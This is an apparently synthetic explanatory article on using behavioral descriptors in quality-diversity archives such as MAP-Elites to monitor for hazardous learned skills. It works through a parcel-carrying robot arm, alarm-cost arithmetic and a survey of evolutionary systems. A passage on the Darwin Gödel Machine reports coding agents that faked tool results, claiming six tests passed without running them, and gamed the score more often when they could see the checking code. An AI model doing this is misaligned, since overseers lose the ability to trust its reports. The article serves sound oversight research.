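# Using Behavioral Descriptors in Quality-Diversity Archives to Detect Hazardous Skills

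## How a quality-diversity archive works and what a hazard monitor would read from it

Quality-diversity (QD) algorithms search for a collection of good solutions that behave differently from one another, while most optimizers return a single best answer. A QD run on a six-legged robot typically returns a few thousand solutions. One walks forward, another turns right, another backs up, and each is the best of its kind that the run has found. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) describes engineers browsing such collections for a design they like, and damaged robots using them to find a gait that still works.

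The algorithm tells one kind of solution from another by its behavioral descriptor, a short list of numbers or categories that summarizes how the solution behaves. Each entry in the list is an axis. Fitness is a separate score. According to Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, the descriptor typically describes how a solution solves the problem, while fitness describes how well it does so.

A run may discover hazardous skills, meaning learned behaviors that could cause a harm someone named in advance or would recognize on inspection. The algorithm already computes a descriptor for every candidate it evaluates, so the people responsible for the run could use the descriptors to look for these skills early. Whether the descriptors are useful for this depends on what the algorithm measures, keeps and discards.

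### A robot arm that moves parcels

For example, a simulated robot arm might learn to carry a parcel from a fixed pickup point to anywhere on a patch of floor two meters square. A solution x is the list of numbers that sets the arm's movement. The fitness f(x) is higher when the parcel comes to rest sooner. The descriptor b(x) gives the two coordinates of the parcel's final position, and the archive divides the floor into a 20 by 20 grid of ten-centimeter square cells. In the depot where the arm will later work, a person stands at a known spot within its reach. The hazardous skill is a fast swing through that spot.

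The example is invented, but it resembles published experiments. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) simulates a flat arm with four joints that knocks a puck around a walled table. Each solution is eight joint angles, and the hand-written descriptor is the puck's final position. *Model-Based Quality-Diversity Search for Efficient Robot Learning* (Keller, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2020) simulates a KUKA arm pushing a cube or a sphere over a table, and also describes each skill by where the object stopped. A 20 by 20 grid is not unusual either. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026) uses one to sort molecules by their numbers of heavy atoms and bonds.

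Grillotti and Cully penalize fast joint movement in their fitness function, which would discourage a violent swing. The parcel arm's fitness function instead rewards speed, so the search would favor a route through the person's spot if that route were the quickest.

### The MAP-Elites loop

The best-known QD algorithm is MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in full. The archive is the stored collection of solutions. A cell is one region of descriptor space, it holds at most one solution, and that solution, the fittest found there so far, is the cell's elite. The run begins with a batch of random solutions, which the algorithm evaluates and sorts into cells. It then repeats five steps, often millions of times:

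1. Pick a parent x at random from the filled cells, each with the same chance.
2. Copy x and change the copy at random, which gives a new solution x′.
3. Run x′ in the simulator and compute its fitness f(x′) and descriptor b(x′).
4. Find the cell c that contains b(x′).
5. Store x′ in c if c is empty or if f(x′) > f(y), where y is the current elite of c. Otherwise discard x′.

When x′ wins, the algorithm discards y. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) analyzes a version in which the inequality is strict, so a tie leaves the old elite in place. Solutions compete only within their cell, so a mediocre solution survives and keeps producing offspring as long as nothing better lands in its cell.

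In one example, the arm sets a parcel down at 0.73 m across and 1.58 m up, which is column 7, row 15, counting from zero. The elite in that cell takes 4.0 seconds and goes around the person, while the newcomer takes 3.1 seconds by going straight through the space the person occupies. Under step 5, the newcomer replaces the old elite, so the archive now contains a hazardous skill, but its descriptor still falls in the same cell. The jump in stored fitness is only a weak clue, because a harmless improvement could produce the same jump.

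Mouret and Clune note that many solutions, perhaps infinitely many, can map to the same cell, which they use to explain why one cannot search descriptor space directly. This is the main difficulty for a hazard monitor, because hazardous and harmless solutions can fall into the same cell. They also note that a cell may stay empty either because no possible solution maps to it or because the search has failed to find one that does. An empty cell is therefore poor evidence that a skill is out of reach.

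A hazardous elite also serves as a parent for new solutions. In their neural-network experiment, Mouret and Clune found that most of the elites they sampled had parents nearby in descriptor space, though whole lineages traveled a long way across the map. If the parcel arm behaves similarly, a swing that becomes the elite in one cell will probably soon appear in neighboring cells. A monitor would then have more than one chance to notice it, but deleting a single elite would not remove the skill.

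### What the archive throws away

An archive keeps only a small fraction of the solutions evaluated during a run. In *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, Cully and Demiris (2017) tested a simulated arm with eight joints, evaluating 200 solutions in each of 50,000 iterations, or ten million in total. The grid had 100 by 100 cells, so at most one solution in a thousand could still be in the archive at the end.

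A hazard monitor should read each solution as the simulator finishes with it and keep its own log, because the archive can lose the evidence of a hazardous skill. Suppose a later solution reaches column 7, row 15 in 2.9 seconds by a safe route. It replaces the swing, and anyone who opens the archive the next morning sees nothing wrong, even though the run discovered the skill and may have bred new solutions from it in the meantime. Keeping the log mostly requires extra storage. Keller and colleagues already did something similar for other reasons. Their algorithm uses a separate archive to save every skill it rejects or removes.

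Even a complete log contains only what someone chose to measure. In the Cully and Demiris arm experiment, the descriptor is the gripper's final position, and the simulation leaves out the path the arm takes to get there, so a monitor could not find a dangerous swing in that data. Grillotti and Cully did record the path in their experiment, saving a puck's position every tenth of a second. This produced 100 numbers per solution, compared with two in the hand-written descriptor. They point out that a search on end positions aims for diverse end positions, not diverse trajectories. The arm benchmark has since grown to 128 joints in *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026), but its descriptor is still the gripper's final position.

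### Archives without a grid

Grids need boundaries fixed in advance, and the number of cells multiplies with every added axis. Some QD algorithms therefore use an unstructured archive, which has no cells and admits solutions based on their distance from those already stored. In the version by Cully and Demiris, a new solution is added if its nearest neighbor in descriptor space is farther away than a threshold l. Otherwise, it can replace that neighbor only if it is far enough from the second-nearest solution and improves on the neighbor in fitness or novelty without losing too much of the other.

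Simpler replacement rules had a flaw that bears on monitoring. Solutions near the edge of the collection kept losing to slightly fitter ones closer to the middle, and the border wore away. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues call this the erosion effect. Unusual behavior lives at the edges, so an eroding archive loses the entries that a safety reviewer might most want to see. (Being unusual and being hazardous are different things, of course. The parcel arm's swing can end in the dead center of the floor.)

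A newer design drops the threshold as well. Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, score each solution by how far it lies from solutions that outperform it, then rank the whole pool and keep the top N. In the form that Calamita and colleagues use, the score is the average descriptor distance to the three nearest solutions of equal or higher fitness:

f̃(x) = ⅓ · (‖b(x) − b(x₁)‖ + ‖b(x) − b(x₂)‖ + ‖b(x) − b(x₃)‖)

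A solution that nothing matches or beats gets an infinite score and always stays. The algorithm ranks solutions again every generation, so a new solution anywhere in descriptor space can push out an existing one, whereas in MAP-Elites only another solution in the same cell can.

Calamita and colleagues compared what helps a solution enter an archive with what helps it remain there. Roughly 13 percent of offspring entered the archive on the arm task, and about 4 percent did on one of two simulated walking tasks. Offspring of parents with short family lines entered more easily, while offspring of parents with long ones were more likely to remain 1,000 generations later. The experiments did not involve hazards, but they suggest that the solutions in an archive at any given time are a skewed sample of what the run has produced, and that the skew is hard to predict.

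### Why descriptors exist

Quality-diversity archives were developed outside safety research. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search, which dates from 2008, dropped the objective and rewarded solutions only for differing from earlier ones. The standard example is a maze where heading straight for the exit leads to a dead end, so a search must first move away from the exit to reach it. Their 2011 follow-up reintroduced quality by having each solution compete with its neighbors in descriptor space. MAP-Elites simplified the idea to a grid with one elite per cell.

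The descriptors in these systems were meant to spread out the search. Mouret and Clune let the user pick whatever dimensions seem interesting, such as a robot's height and weight or the aggressiveness of a chess program. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) likewise describes expert users setting the descriptors. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to evolve practice problems for training a language model, and its axes are categories. The purpose is the same in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), where a language model writes the descriptor code for a robot arm from a prompt whose stated aim is to "encourage exploration in behavioral space". The code samples the scene at four moments, such as the first contact between gripper and object. These moments are a sensible choice for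 telling grasps apart, but the descriptor would miss a fast swing that falls entirely between them.

Algorithms can also learn descriptors from raw recordings of behavior, without anyone writing the axes down. They too exist to organize the search.

### The monitoring task

Let h(x) be 1 if a solution is hazardous and 0 if it is not. For the parcel arm, h(x) = 1 if any part of the arm is ever inside the person's spot while moving faster than a set limit. The QD algorithm is not given h. A monitor receives b(x), and usually f(x), and must decide from these whether to raise an alarm, meaning a call to pause the run or review the solution. It must do this during the run, as new candidates keep arriving.

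Because h is easy to write down for the parcel arm, a monitor should compute it directly if the simulator records speed and position along the whole path. Inferring h from descriptors is useful when that recording is missing, when checking h for every candidate would take too many resources, or when people would recognize the hazard but cannot yet define it in code. The example uses a simple h so that readers can tell when a monitor is wrong.

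It can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a hazardous solution that raises no alarm. A false alarm is an alarm on a harmless one. Suppose the arm has tried 10,000 solutions, 50 of them hazardous, and the monitor raises an alarm on 200 (the figures are made up):

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Harmless | 160 (false alarms) | 9,790 | 9,950 |

Recall is the share of hazardous solutions that the monitor catches, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 40 of 200, or 20 percent. (Readers who go to the 2015 paper should know that Mouret and Clune use "precision" for something else, the quality of the solutions in the cells that a run fills, relative to the best known for those cells.)

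Precision depends on how rare the hazard is. If only 5 of the 10,000 solutions are hazardous, the same monitor, with 80 percent recall and a 1.6 percent false positive rate, catches 4 of them and still raises about 160 false alarms, so precision drops to roughly 2 percent. A reviewer would open about forty harmless recordings for each real swing. Over ten million evaluations, the same rate would produce about 160,000 false alarms, too many to review by hand.

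### How little direct evidence there is

No published study appears to have measured how well the descriptors of a QD run detect hazardous skills, in robot arms or any other system. Many studies have tested how well descriptors do their original job of producing varied and capable collections. The case for or against using them as hazard monitors therefore has to rest on how the algorithms work and on results from related problems.

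The closest related work uses QD to search for failures. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) describes evolving terrains to uncover many different ways a walking robot can fail. Calamita and colleagues also give failure discovery as a motive for QD, though they ran their own tests on standard benchmarks. In this work the designer sets up the search to find failures, whereas a hazard monitor has to identify hazardous skills that the search was not set up to find.

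In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) considered searches that keep producing new kinds of solution. They suggested a MAP-Elites benchmark with a list of undesirable niches but did not run it. They offered few confident recommendations and called the safety of such searches "a relatively unstudied and complex problem".

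## When a descriptor can reveal a hazardous skill

An alarm that uses only a solution's cell must treat every solution in that cell alike. In column 7, row 15 of the parcel arm's grid, it must flag both the swing and the safe route around the person, or neither. A cell that receives both hazardous and harmless solutions is a mixed cell. The best performance the alarm can achieve in a mixed cell depends on the cell's hazard rate, P(h|c), the share of solutions landing in cell c that are hazardous.

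Detection therefore requires hazard rates that differ between cells. The monitor could be perfect if every cell had a rate of either 0 or 1. If every cell had the same rate, knowing the cell would add nothing to knowing the overall rate, and extra data would only improve the estimate of that rate.

No rule that a monitor applies to a movement's cell can do better than the best rule for the full recording, because someone with the recording could work out the cell and apply the same rule. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) gives the argument in general form, for any observation that someone processes before making a decision.

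Designers usually choose QD descriptors before anyone has named a hazard, which further limits what the descriptors can reveal. De Heide (2026), in *Statistical reduction before the target is known*, proves a limit on such early choices in problems with finitely many outcomes. A summary of the data preserves the best achievable result for every possible later decision only if it is sufficient, meaning that the details it drops carry no further information about the unknown quantity. If every distinct observation bears differently on the unknown, only the complete data will do. De Heide notes that a coarser summary may be enough for a restricted set of decisions, so a designer who can name the hazard in advance may need only one well-chosen number.

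### The cost of the best alarm

Let C_M be the cost of a miss, C_F the cost of a false alarm, and n_c the number of solutions that land in cell c. Raising an alarm on the whole cell costs C_F for each harmless solution in it. Staying silent costs C_M for each hazardous one. The best rule takes the cheaper option in every cell, so its expected cost is

Cost = Σ_c n_c · min( C_M · P(h|c), C_F · (1 − P(h|c)) )

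The two options have the same expected loss when P(h|c) = C_F / (C_F + C_M). If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 1/101, just under 1 percent, so the monitor should raise an alarm even on a cell where 98 of every 100 solutions are harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about credit cards, where a bank can be right to refuse a large transaction that is probably legitimate.

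The formula assumes that the monitor has the true value of every hazard rate. A real monitor has to estimate them, so it will usually do worse. The formula also penalizes every miss separately, which may be too harsh if twenty hazardous solutions are variants of one swing and catching any of them would lead a reviewer to the rest.

### Ten thousand controllers

Suppose a run evaluates 10,000 solutions, each a controller for the parcel arm, and 200 of them are hazardous. Hazardous and safe controllers both spread evenly over the 400 position cells, so each cell receives 25 controllers and has an expected hazard rate of 2 percent. In any one run, some cells would contain a hazardous controller and others would not, but which cells do is due to chance and would change from run to run. The penalty is 100 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm.

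Since 2 percent is above the break-even rate, the best rule raises an alarm on every cell. This produces 9,800 false alarms and a total loss of 9,800, compared with 20,000 for never raising an alarm. Position contributes nothing here, because the monitor would raise the same alarms without using it.

We now add a five-bin axis for the arm's top speed near the person. The fastest bin holds 180 hazardous controllers and 220 harmless ones. The other 20 hazardous controllers are spread evenly over the four slower bins, which hold 2,400 controllers each. The hazard rate is 45 percent in the fastest bin and about 0.2 percent in the others, so the best rule raises an alarm only for controllers in the fastest bin. Its loss is 220 from false alarms and 2,000 from misses.

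| Rule | Recall | Precision | Wrong decisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 0% | none | 200 (2.0%) | 20,000 |
| Always raise an alarm | 100% | 2% | 9,800 (98%) | 9,800 |
| Alarm on the fastest bin | 90% | 45% | 240 (2.4%) | 2,220 |

The error rate, which is the share of wrong decisions, is a poor way to rank these rules because it puts the monitor that misses every hazard first. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that accuracy, which is one minus the error rate, tracks expected loss only when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. In that case the break-even rate is one half, and even the fastest bin is below it. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences.

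Precision of 45 percent at 90 percent recall may also be too optimistic. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to detect early cancerous changes in images of the esophagus. The organizers tested systems from eleven teams on a set with 100 normal images for every abnormal one. Several systems separated the two kinds of image well overall, but most had low precision when set to catch 90 percent of the abnormal images.

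The benefit of the speed axis depends on the penalty for a miss. Raising the penalty from 100 to 500 lowers the break-even rate to just below the hazard rate of the slower bins. The best rule is then to raise an alarm on everything, with a loss of 9,800, the same as without the axis. Elkan explains why in a discussion of decision trees, which classify cases by repeatedly splitting them into groups. Splitting a group never raises the expected loss, and it lowers the loss only if the best decision changes in at least one part. A proposed axis therefore helps only if at least one of its bins would switch the monitor from alarm to silence, or back.

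The calculation changes when reviewers have a fixed amount of time, a case that Flores and colleagues treat separately. If the reviewers can open 200 recordings, the monitor should send them solutions from the cells with the highest hazard rates. They would find about 4 hazardous controllers using position alone and about 90 with the speed axis.

### Failure rates measured cell by cell

The nearest published measurement of P(h|c) comes from software testing. In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) used MAP-Elites to evolve virtual roads that make a self-driving car leave its lane. For each cell, they divided the number of roads that caused a failure by the number generated there. They marked a cell as high-risk only if this share was above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 0.65, because the search had generated only a few roads in some cells.

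One map classified roads by their number of turns and the radius of their sharpest curve. It showed no high-risk region, even though each run produced about 143 failures, presumably because failing and harmless roads shared cells. Two maps that included the car's average distance from the center of its lane showed clear high-risk regions.

The axis in that second result nearly measures the failure itself, because the car fails by straying too far from the center, so the result is less surprising than it looks. The parcel arm's speed axis works for the same reason. The experiment is good evidence for measuring something close to the harm, but little evidence that axes chosen for other purposes will detect it. The archive also held test roads, whereas a hazard monitor would examine controllers, and the search was designed to find failures, so the rates do not show how often failures would appear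 in an ordinary run.

### How a hazard escapes

A hazardous skill can go unnoticed because no axis measures it, because the bins are too coarse, or because it appears only in situations the evaluation leaves out, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

A maze experiment shows the effect of a missing axis in the descriptor. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, evolved controllers that steer a small simulated robot to the middle of a maze. They then tested the archives in 16 altered mazes, each with only one open route to the goal. Their simplest descriptor was the robot's final position, which, as they note, cannot separate different routes to the same place. In the typical run, the archives built on final position still contained, for each altered maze, a controller that could get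 to or very near the goal. The archives held many different routes, but the descriptor gave no way to tell which controller took which. Such an archive could also contain a hazardous route, which someone would have to find by other means, such as watching a sample of recordings.

Coarse bins weaken an axis that does measure the hazard. If the designer of the parcel arm's speed axis merged the two fastest bins, the merged bin would hold 185 hazardous controllers among 2,800. The best rule would still raise an alarm on it, but the total cost would rise from 2,220 to 4,115. (Measurement noise has a similar effect when it pushes solutions into the wrong bin.)

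Very fine bins cause trouble too. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that predicts when an agent trained by trial and error is about to break a safety rule. The monitor groups the agent's situations by sorting its estimates of future reward into buckets. On a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, predictions were most accurate with buckets between 0.1 and 0.3 wide. Wider buckets generally lost useful detail, while much narrower ones created so many groups that the classifier struggled to learn from them. On a task with a car in a valley, the best widths ran from 0.5 to 1,000, so the right width depends on the task. The monitor watches one agent at a time, but anyone estimating hazard rates for an archive faces the same trade-off. Logging the raw descriptor values, which the algorithm computes before it assigns a cell, lets the monitor's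 designer redraw the bins later.

No choice of bins can reveal a hazardous skill if the evaluation leaves out the situation that makes it dangerous. If the simulator always gives the arm a one-kilogram parcel, a controller that swings wide only when it carries five kilograms will look harmless on every axis. Vassiliades and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with a six-legged robot. They built archives on an intact robot, describing each gait by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, and then retested the gaits with one leg removed. The best speed fell from a median of 0.47 meters per second to an average of 0.34 across the six damaged versions, but the stored descriptors still described the intact robot.

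Running more tests may not uncover missed failures if the tests all vary the same things. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) compares three coordinate systems for generating robot test cases. With random sampling, tests using coordinates built around the robot's task reached two major failure regions. Tests using ordinary spatial coordinates reached only one, as did tests using coordinates derived statistically from the data. The choice of coordinates can therefore determine which failures the tests produce, and so which ones a monitor has a chance to detect.

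### What more axes cost

Adding an axis for every conceivable hazard makes the archive much harder to fill. A grid with k bins on each of d axes has k^d cells. Adding the speed axis increased the parcel arm's archive from 400 cells to 2,000, and three more five-bin axes would increase it to 250,000. Ten thousand controllers could then fill at most 4 percent of the cells.

Vassiliades and colleagues measured this growth in their maze, using descriptors that recorded the robot's position at one, five or ten points along its route. Every run had 200,000 evaluations.

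| Axes | Bins per axis | Cells | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 5,041 | 72% |
| 10 | 3 | 59,049 | 9% |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 0.5% |

The number of filled cells works out to roughly 3,600, 5,300 and 5,200, so going from 10 axes to 20 added a million cells but barely changed the number filled. The bins also became much coarser, with each of the 20 axes split into only two halves. Adding axes to catch an unmeasured hazard can therefore make a hazard that the old axes caught harder to distinguish.

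Thinly filled cells also make hazard rates hard to estimate. In the 10,000-controller example, the fastest speed bin has 400 controllers spread over 400 positions, or about one per cell. Final position is unrelated to the hazard in this example, so the monitor can pool controllers across positions and estimate five hazard rates, one for each speed bin. Elkan describes the same simplification for decision trees, where a split can be removed without effect if every branch below it leads to the same decision.

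A monitor may also have to answer questions about several hazards that nobody has named yet. De Heide analyzes an extreme case with m unknowns, where each measurement is informative about only one of them and someone chooses the question after measurement ends. Preparing for any of the m questions takes, on average, exactly m times as many measurements as preparing for one. De Heide warns that this result does not hold in general, since it assumes that no measurement helps with two questions. A recording of the arm's whole path would help answer many questions.

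Long descriptors such as whole paths are impractical on a grid. Vassiliades and colleagues designed CVT-MAP-Elites to handle them by fixing the number of cells in advance. The method scatters many random points over descriptor space, groups them into k clusters, and uses the center of each cluster to define a region called a Voronoi cell. Each solution belongs to the cell with the nearest center, and the rest of MAP-Elites is unchanged. With 5,000 cells, the method handled maze descriptors of up to 1,000 numbers and filled 36 percent of the cells.

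Adding axes makes each cell larger if the number of cells stays the same, as Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) point out in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*. If 10,000 roughly cubic cells divide a space whose axes all run from 0 to 1, each cell is 0.01 wide with two axes and about 0.4 wide with ten. In *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*, Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the CMA-MAE algorithm with 10,000 cells on a benchmark designed to make solutions bunch together. With ten axes, the number of different cells that each round's 540 solutions landed in eventually fell to 30. This crowding stalls the search. It also makes monitoring harder, because hazardous and harmless solutions have more opportunities to share a cell.

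The nearest center also depends on all the axes, so one speed measurement among fifty position measurements would have little effect on which cell a solution is placed in. Vassiliades and colleagues suggest that a designer could place the centers more densely along chosen axes, which would help here, but they did not test this.

Voronoi cells make it practical to include the arm's path in the descriptor, and the path might reveal the swing. But the designer still has to choose which measurements to include.

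## Designing hazard axes by hand

In most QD work, researchers pick the descriptor by hand to suit the task, according to *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019). They usually start from the kinds of variety they hope to see. To design an axis that reveals a hazard, they have to start from the harm and work back to something the simulator can measure.

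The procedure here is an apparently untested proposal that adapts the way designers choose ordinary axes.

1. Name the harm. For the parcel arm, a moving part of the arm hits the person and injures them.
2. Trace the behavior that leads to it. The arm injures the person by hitting hard, so some part of it must be moving fast when it reaches the person's spot.
3. Choose a measurable quantity on that path, such as the arm's speed near the person.
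4. Set the range and the bins, with one bin edge at the speed above which a hit would cause injury.
5. Check the axis against solutions of known status, meaning movements that someone has already judged hazardous or harmless.

The harm in step 1 has to be specific, because "unsafe movement" is too vague to measure. Being specific may also reveal more than one harm. For example, the arm could injure the person at low speed by pressing them against a wall, so that harm needs its own axis.

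Step 3 usually involves a compromise. Contact force is more closely tied to injury than speed is, but the simulator can compute it only if there is a simulated person for the arm to hit. The driving tests by Zohdinasab and colleagues support choosing a measure as close to the harm as the simulator allows.

### The parcel arm's speed axis

Let v_p(t) be the speed of part p of the arm at time t, and d_p(t) its distance from the person's spot, which is zero inside the spot. The axis is

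a(x) = the largest v_p(t) over all parts p and times t with d_p(t) ≤ r

with a(x) = 0 if no part ever comes within distance r. If r = 0, checking whether a(x) is above the speed limit is the same as computing h(x). A designer might still want a margin of, say, 20 centimeters, because a real person will not stand exactly on the mark and because near misses are worth knowing about. The margin adds false alarms from movements that pass quickly just outside the spot. In the earlier example with 10,000 controllers, the 220 harmless ones in the fastest bin could be movements like these.

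Gaps in the log could explain why 20 hazardous controllers ended up in the slower bins. If the simulator saves speed and position every tenth of a second, a part moving at 3 meters per second travels 30 centimeters between entries. It could cross a corner of the spot without being recorded there, or reach its top speed between two entries. The simulator can avoid this by updating the maximum at every internal time step, which also means storing only one number per solution.

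Suppose the limit is 1 meter per second (an invented figure; a real depot would take its limit from a safety assessment). Sensible bin edges would be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A bin from 0.8 to 1.2 would be a poor choice because it mixes movements on both sides of the limit. The top bin should have no upper edge, since this run rewards speed and will probably produce faster movements than any in a trial batch. Mouret and Clune describe a version of MAP-Elites that starts with large cells and divides them at preset points in the run. A hazard axis could do the same if it had an edge at the limit from the start.

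For step 5, the designer needs movements that could fool the axis. These four are invented:

| Movement | Status | Top speed anywhere | Closest distance to the spot | Top speed within 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast swing through the spot | Hazardous | 3.0 m/s | 0 cm | 3.0 m/s |
| Slow pass through the spot | Harmless | 0.4 m/s | 0 cm | 0.4 m/s |
| Fast swing on the far side | Harmless | 3.0 m/s | 90 cm | 0 m/s |
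| Fast pass just outside the spot | Harmless | 3.0 m/s | 10 cm | 2.8 m/s |

Top speed anywhere cannot separate the hazardous swing from the swing on the far side, and closest distance cannot separate it from the slow pass. Speed near the person separates it from both but raises a false alarm on the last movement. If the designer had tested only the hazardous swing and a slow movement on the far side, all three measurements would have looked equally good.

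An axis chosen because it does well on known cases may do badly on new ones. Bossens and Tarapore (2021), in *On the Use of Feature-Maps and Parameter Control*, saw a similar problem when they automated the choice of axes for a simulated arm with eight joints. One version of their system picked four axes from a list of 14 hand-written features, favoring those that kept the archive useful when a joint was stuck. They then tested the archives on a different kind of damage, a fixed shift in a joint's angle. Only 5 to 25 percent of the solutions in these archives still avoided hitting the wall or the arm itself, compared with 25 to 100 percent when the axes combined all the features. The experiment concerned damage recovery, but it is a good reason to test a hazard axis on known cases that weren't used to choose it, preferably of a different kind.

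### Axes in use

The foot-contact axes that Vassiliades and colleagues used for their six-legged robot could reveal a gait that hops or drags a leg, but not where the robot goes or how hard its feet land. An axis for final position could reveal when a robot ends up somewhere it should not be.

Bossens and Tarapore compared four hand-made descriptors on their robot arm. Two give the gripper's final position, in Cartesian or polar coordinates, and two summarize the joint angles. The joint angles could reveal a pose that traps something between two segments of the arm, which the gripper's position alone would not show. None of the four records speed. The system also discards any movement that makes the arm hit itself or the wall, so these movements never enter the archive or the larger database behind it. This is reasonable for building a collection of usable movements, but a hazard monitor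 should include them in its own log.

In *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces*, Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2025) evolved four-second sounds using two hand-designed axes. These were spectral slope, which describes how quickly a sound's energy falls off toward high frequencies, and spectral rolloff, the frequency below which most of the energy lies. They ranked about ten such features on roughly 290,000 recordings and chose these two because they varied a lot and correlated little with other features. This method works well for spreading sounds over a grid, but it doesn't take harm into account.

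If the harm were hearing damage, the axes could identify shrill sounds but would be a poor guide to loudness. The researchers also computed a larger set of 96 features, but deliberately left out the coefficient that mostly tracks overall energy. In a separate experiment, they scored sounds with detectors for clicks, noise bursts and long stretches at maximum amplitude. Those detectors would be a better starting point for designing hazard axes.

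**Evolved programs.** In several recent systems, a language model rewrites programs and an automatic scorer rates them. Not all of these systems store useful behavioral descriptors. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system whose database is inspired by MAP-Elites and by island models, which keep several separate populations, but the paper does not name any axes. The database stores each program's scores and outputs. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, each entry also records the program's ancestry, so a reviewer who finds a hazardous program could look up its parents.

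OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, does have a grid. It sorts programs by features such as complexity and diversity, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025). *RankEvolve* (2026), which describes a search for better document-retrieval algorithms, measures complexity by code length and diversity by edit distance from the rest of the population. DeepEvolve, the system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), uses similar measures and adds performance as a third dimension. The archive can greatly affect the results. When *CodeEvolve* (2025) tested the parts of its system separately, it needed MAP-Elites to surpass AlphaEvolve's results.

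Code length and edit distance describe a program's text, not what the program does. An edit that makes a program delete a user's files might add a single line and barely move the program on either axis. A program's edit distance from the population can also change as the population changes, so an alarm limit set on the first day might flag different programs a week later.

To place programs on hazard axes, a designer would have to run them and could then count the files each program changes outside its own folder, or the network connections it attempts. OpenEvolve would allow this because users define the grid's features, as *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) explains. A designer could also check programs outside the grid. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second AI agent reviews new programs and rejects those that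 exploit the scoring function.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system keeps an archive of every agent that runs and can still edit code, but it has no behavioral descriptor. It tends to choose parents with high benchmark scores and few offspring, and its successor in *Hyperagents* (2026) chooses them in much the same way. A descriptor-based monitor would have no input from either system unless someone added measurements.

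Zhang and colleagues built one such measurement by hand to detect faked tool use, and it closely follows the first three steps of the procedure. When its input grew very long, the language model behind the agents sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one case, it reported that six software tests had passed. The researchers therefore made the system insert a special marker whenever a tool really ran, then searched the model's own text for copies of the marker.

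The detector is easy to understand, but it would miss a model that invented a result without copying the marker. The researchers partly addressed this by also checking whether the agent used tools in every call to the model. They also hid the checking code from the agents, because the agents gamed the score more often when they could see it.

The last two columns of this table are inferences from what each axis measures, not test results.

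| System | Axes | Could show | Would hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged robot of Vassiliades and colleagues | Time each foot spends on the ground | Hopping or dragging a leg | Walking into a person |
| Arm of Bossens and Tarapore | Final gripper position | Stopping in a forbidden area | A fast swing on the way there |
| The same arm | Joint angles | A pose that could trap a hand | The speed of the movement |
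| Sounds of Jónsson and colleagues | Spectral slope and rolloff | Shrill sounds | Dangerous loudness |
| Programs in *RankEvolve* | Code length and edit distance | Sudden growth or unusual code | A short edit that deletes files |
| AlphaEvolve | Not named | Unknown | Unknown |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | None | Nothing without added measurements | Anything the scores and logs miss |

Archives for testing language models have used fixed risk categories as an axis. Each cell's label in these archives records what the tester requested, not the model's measured behavior.

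### How the choice of descriptor changes the search

An axis that the algorithm uses to organize its archive also affects which skills the run discovers, and therefore which hazards can appear. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, studied how descriptors affect search, using simulated wheeled robots in three mazes. They described each robot either by its final position or by the direction it mostly faced (north, east, south or west) during each fifth of the trial. Robots that stopped closer to the goal had higher fitness, and all three mazes had misleading dead ends.

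The two descriptors differ in what Pugh, Soros and Stanley call alignment, the degree to which finding new behavior also tends to lead to higher fitness. They describe two signs of good alignment, a narrow range of fitness values for each behavior and similar best fitness among neighboring behaviors. In a maze, final position shows both signs. Heading is poorly aligned because a search could find every possible sequence of headings without any robot reaching the goal. *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (2015) had already shown that alignment affects how well QD algorithms perform, and the later study added two much harder mazes.

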